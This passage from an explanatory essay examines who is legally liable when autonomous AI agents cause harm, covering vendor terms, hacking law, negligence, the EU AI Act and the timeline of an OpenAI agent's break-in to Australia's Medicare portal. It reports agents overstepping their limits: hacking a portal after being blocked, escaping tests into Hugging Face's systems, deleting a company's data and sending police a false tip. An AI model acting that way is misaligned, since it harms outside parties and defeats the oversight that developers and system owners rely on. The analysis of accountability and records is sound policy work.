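Vendors try to settle many of these matters in advance by contract. Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, compared 14 policy documents from nine coding-tool providers, as they stood in February 2026. Two researchers read each document separately and recorded how it handled ownership, liability, data and delegated use.

All nine providers gave users both rights to the output and responsibility for it. Users generally own the code a tool produces, but must make sure it is correct and lawful. OpenAI tells users to evaluate the output, with human review "as appropriate". GitHub makes Copilot users responsible for ensuring that the tool's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights.

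Providers handle losses differently. Cursor, Replit and JetBrains require users to cover certain claims or losses that arise from their use of the product. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater, so someone on a free plan who lost data worth $200,000 could recover at most $100 under the cap. OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, but not if they disabled or ignored its safety features.

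Treude argues that this arrangement made sense when a person used a model as a sophisticated autocomplete. It fits autonomous agents badly, because the documents treat an agent's actions as the user's own. Anthropic's terms already cover "Actions", including operations on other software, and put them at the user's own risk too.

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026), a study of generative AI services more broadly, also found that every set of terms it examined made users solely responsible for both inputs and outputs, but none explained how users could control which outputs their inputs produced.

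Some vendors also sell features that remove the checks their terms rely on. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), Cursor's terms of August 2026 make the user responsible for evaluating suggestions but also allow a feature that runs code "without manual review or confirmation". Another Cursor product can approve pull requests using criteria the customer set once. GitHub describes the permission prompt as a key safety mechanism in its documentation, but also describes an autopilot mode that lets the user turn the prompt off.

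*Where Accountability Lives* points out that under contract law, a person can delegate a check and still be responsible for the result. Morally, though, a vendor that encourages customers to stop checking has weaker grounds for blaming them when they stop.

Treude's sample is limited because it includes consumer terms, and large companies often negotiate better ones. One document also dates from 2023. Courts don't enforce every clause that a vendor writes. More importantly, a contract binds only the people who accept it. If the shop's agent breaks into a competitor's systems, the competitor can try to sue anyone it likes, because it never agreed to a $100 cap.

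### Hacking laws and the missing intent

Laws against unauthorised access were written for people. The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and thinks Congress may need to act.

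When a criminal tells an agent to rob a particular company, the criminal is clearly responsible under the law, because the agent is just the means. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) similarly summarizes a recent ruling by that appeals court as meaning that an agent can't violate hacking law but the person behind it might. OpenAI's case is much harder because the company meant its agents to hack the test software, but no evidence suggests that anyone there wanted them to enter Hugging Face.

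Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), an analysis by lawyers, suggests that a recklessness standard in one part of the CFAA might get around this problem if a company deliberately disabled safeguards while leaving a connection to the outside. But that part applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage, so a prosecutor would still have to show that someone intended the access.

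Suing under the CFAA is another possible route for victims, according to Mondaq, but it has a similar obstacle because they must show that somebody violated the act. Congress also ruled out CFAA suits over negligent software design, which is probably the most natural complaint against a company whose agent escaped.

Tucker (2026) reports in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* that some legal experts expect criminal cases to face an extremely high burden. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that a company would have to be at least reckless, which he explained as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). Criminal law often defines recklessness less strictly, as knowingly ignoring a serious risk, but even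 then a prosecutor would need evidence of what particular people at the company knew.

An agent can also harm strangers without entering their systems, and a law about unauthorised access does little to address that kind of harm. In October 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent police in Philadelphia a false tip about a homicide, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

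### Negligence, product liability and tigers

A civil claim for negligence doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the damage. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand suggested comparing the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose an approval step would cost the company $1,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $200,000 loss to its customers from 5% to 1%. The step would prevent an average of $8,000 of harm a year, so leaving it out looks careless.

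Courts can rarely determine whether a developer of advanced AI took reasonable care. Gabriel Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*, argues that a victim would have to establish what counts as reasonable care in training and containing such a model. Developers themselves don't fully know this, and they hold most of the evidence. Hugging Face could argue that OpenAI was careless to relax the model's safeguards, but OpenAI could reply that it had to relax them to learn how dangerous the model was.

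Weil notes that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to do well in an internal exercise, OpenAI would have been liable without any proof that it had hired or supervised the employee carelessly. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit while doing their jobs. For example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer handles a customer too roughly, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. The agents' actions were more like the first case, since they were pursuing the score OpenAI had set them to achieve. But the rule doesn't apply to them, because the law doesn't treat an AI system as an employee or as someone who can commit a wrong.

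Negligence claims should become easier to prove. Calo said it "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" to show that a company could have anticipated such an incident. This also affects ordinary users of agents. In Mondaq's *Autonomous Hacking*, lawyers already advise companies that deploy agents to treat unauthorised hacking as a foreseeable legal risk. A business that ignored such advice would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

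Under product liability law, if a defective product injures someone, its maker may have to pay even without proof that the maker was careless. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative existed, which raises many of the same difficulties as a negligence claim.

Product liability would also fail to cover several of the incidents in which agents broke into outsiders' systems. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was never for sale, so it is hard to call it a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, explicitly covers software and the destruction of data, but it excludes data used for professional purposes. A company like PocketOS would therefore have no claim under it, though someone whose agent deleted her family photographs might.

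Weil proposes that developers should be strictly liable, as keepers of wild animals are, because the activity stays dangerous even when they take reasonable care. Jack Nelson of the software company Ivanti compared the models to tigers when he spoke to Tucker, but he blamed the owner for failing to lock the cage, which is a negligence argument. Under Weil's rule, the owner would be liable even if the cage had been properly locked.

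Strict liability seems right when a developer's own tests harm strangers. The developer chooses the set-up, holds the records and benefits from the results, while the victims didn't agree to take part. Strict liability could make companies less willing to run dangerous tests, but mostly tests connected to other people's systems. A developer that used a sealed simulation would face little risk of liability.

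The case for making the developer pay for every loss is weaker when a customer runs the agent. The customer decides which credentials the agent gets, so the developer would be insuring customers who gave it unrestricted access. Negligence is a better way to divide these losses because it bases liability on what each party could have prevented.

### What the EU and US states require

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk. Systems used in areas such as critical infrastructure and employment will have to meet standards for accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover. The duties wouldn't normally apply to a shop's coding agent.

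The duties that matter more for coding agents have applied since August 2025 to the developers of the most capable general-purpose models. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the authorities.

The Act exempts AI developed and put into service only for scientific research (Article 2(6)), as well as research and testing before a product reaches the market (Article 2(8)). Happe and colleagues say these exemptions help academics and security firms build hacking agents for defensive purposes. They also say that publishing such an agent as open source might count as putting it into service, which could end the exemption.

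The exemption for testing also excludes tests "in real world conditions", so a developer that deliberately tried its agent on live websites could not rely on the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a test that was meant to stay in a sandbox but escaped.

In the United States, the main laws on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable models) are state laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens someone's life. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents.

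California's definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and the other categories mostly concern catastrophic risks. An agent that broke into a government statistics portal and hurt nobody probably wouldn't qualify. Reports go to the state rather than to the owner of the affected system, and only the state can enforce the law. A company that loses its data to an escaped agent therefore gets neither a warning nor compensation under the law.

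### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

The Medicare case shows why a system's owner needs a warning. In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia, where Medicare is the public health insurance system. The agent hacked Medicare's statistics portal after the portal blocked its access to some information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes the sequence of events using documents tabled in parliament.

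| Date in Australia | What happened | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent got into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed the flaw | 88 |
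| 24 September | The government told the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

The damage was small. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of some program files and settings, listed files, and created and read back a small test file. It found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor".

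The delay was more serious than the damage, because the flaw stayed open while the agency didn't know about it. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, and a criminal could have found it too. OpenAI knew about the flaw for at least 29 days of the delay.

OpenAI said the delay was due to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company should check before it alarms a government, but OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, accepted this at the hearing, saying "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he also promised to notify immediately in future and supported mandatory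 reporting.

The email went to a public address for security tips, where it sat for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office didn't learn of it until nine days after OpenAI sent it, so the government caused part of that delay. The government also hadn't noticed the intrusion. Kwon agreed at the hearing that it might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

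No law required OpenAI to report the breach. Breach laws usually place the duty to report on the organisation that held the data, and don't cover an intruder that later realises what it has done. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify, and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

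On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident, but it didn't publish the review's findings. It plans an AI safety regulator and a bill in 2027. The recommendation on reporting covers "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026), so it could also apply to something like the false tip to the police. The government will also consider an offence of failing to prevent an AI system's crimes, which would avoid the problem of intent by punishing the company's omission.

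A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have solved only part of the problem. If OpenAI had had three days to report, Services Australia would have heard on day 57 instead of day 83. Most of the delay came before the discovery, and a company could avoid such a deadline by not looking for incidents. The law therefore also needs to require developers to monitor their agents. According to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, companies that report in time may get some protection from penalties. That would help as long as they still had to repair the harm.

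It is unresolved whether the break-in was a crime under current law. HeadTopics reports that the agent didn't break any current law. It also reports that the police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, so the lack of an investigation doesn't show that the conduct was legal.

### More than 100 notices and a federal inquiry

OpenAI found the Medicare incident during a review of its agents' past activity. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations, according to Steffen Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*. NDTV's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* reports that the company was searching about 50 petabytes of data and still considered Hugging Face the most serious case.

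Not every organisation that received a notice had been broken into. Four of the organisations were Australian government bodies, and Marles said the agents' contact with three government sites other than Medicare's had been "entirely normal". The tabled documents later showed that this was too generous to OpenAI in one case, since the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. OpenAI was right to notify organisations even about doubtful cases, because each owner can check its own records. But a notice should explain what the agent did, or the owners who most need to act may ignore it.

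On 30 September, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible dangers to consumers, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). Two weeks later, it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports. Engadget adds that the FTC also asked for marketing materials, and that eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law.

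Under consumer protection law, a regulator can pursue a company for misleading its customers or treating them unfairly without proving that anyone meant to hack a website. A company that advertised strong safeguards while its own staff knew of repeated escapes could be liable even if every escape was accidental. But such a case would mainly protect the company's customers, so Hugging Face and Services Australia, which were harmed as outsiders, would need to rely on some other law.

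### What records can settle

Whichever law applies, somebody has to establish whose agent was involved, what it did and who allowed it. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Chan and colleagues examine agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out. An identifier labels an agent's actions and can show which model the agent uses and whom it works for. Companies can also keep records of who approved an action.

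| Record | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Whose agent it was and whom to call | Who ran an agent that arrived without one |
| Activity log | Which commands ran, when, and with which credential and model version | Why the agent chose them |
| Approval record | Who allowed an action and what they saw first | Whether they understood it |

These records would have resolved several of the questions above. Weil notes that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 events without learning which model was behind them. An identifier could have let them call OpenAI on the first day. In the swapped-model example, a log of model versions would show whether the user or the provider had changed the model. At PocketOS, an approval record would have shown whether anyone had seen the deletion before it ran.

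Treude suggests recording separately who started a task, who approved the plan, who carried out the change and who released it. Recording responsibility at each stage is better than reconstructing it after an accident, when everyone involved has a reason to remember events differently.

An identifier works only if the agent can't remove it, so the scaffold or the network should attach it. Criminals will leave identifiers off. Websites could treat unlabelled agents with suspicion, but they would sometimes mistake a person with an unusual browser for an agent. Chan and colleagues also note that people can run agents on their own hardware, where no developer can monitor them. Cloud companies and other service providers could require these agents to carry identifiers, but this would give the companies more power over who may use an agent.

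Agent identifiers and activity logs pose considerable risks to privacy. If an identifier contained the name of the agent's owner, every website could track what the agent did for her, including searches about her health. A random label would be safer if only the issuing company could link it to a customer, and if the company disclosed that link only after a serious incident. A full activity log is even more sensitive because it contains whatever the agent read. At the shop, that could include customers' addresses and a minute-by-minute account of an employee's working day.

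Deleting logs quickly protects these people but can destroy evidence. OpenAI recorded the Medicare break-in up to 54 days after it happened, so logs kept for only 30 days might already have been deleted. Kwon said the company was reviewing tests back to November 2025, almost a year before the hearing. The shop could keep a short record of each action for a year, listing the time, tool, target, credential and model version, and delete the full text after 90 days unless someone has opened an investigation. A developer's test runs should contain far less personal data than a customer's daily work, so the developer can justify keeping full logs of them for longer.
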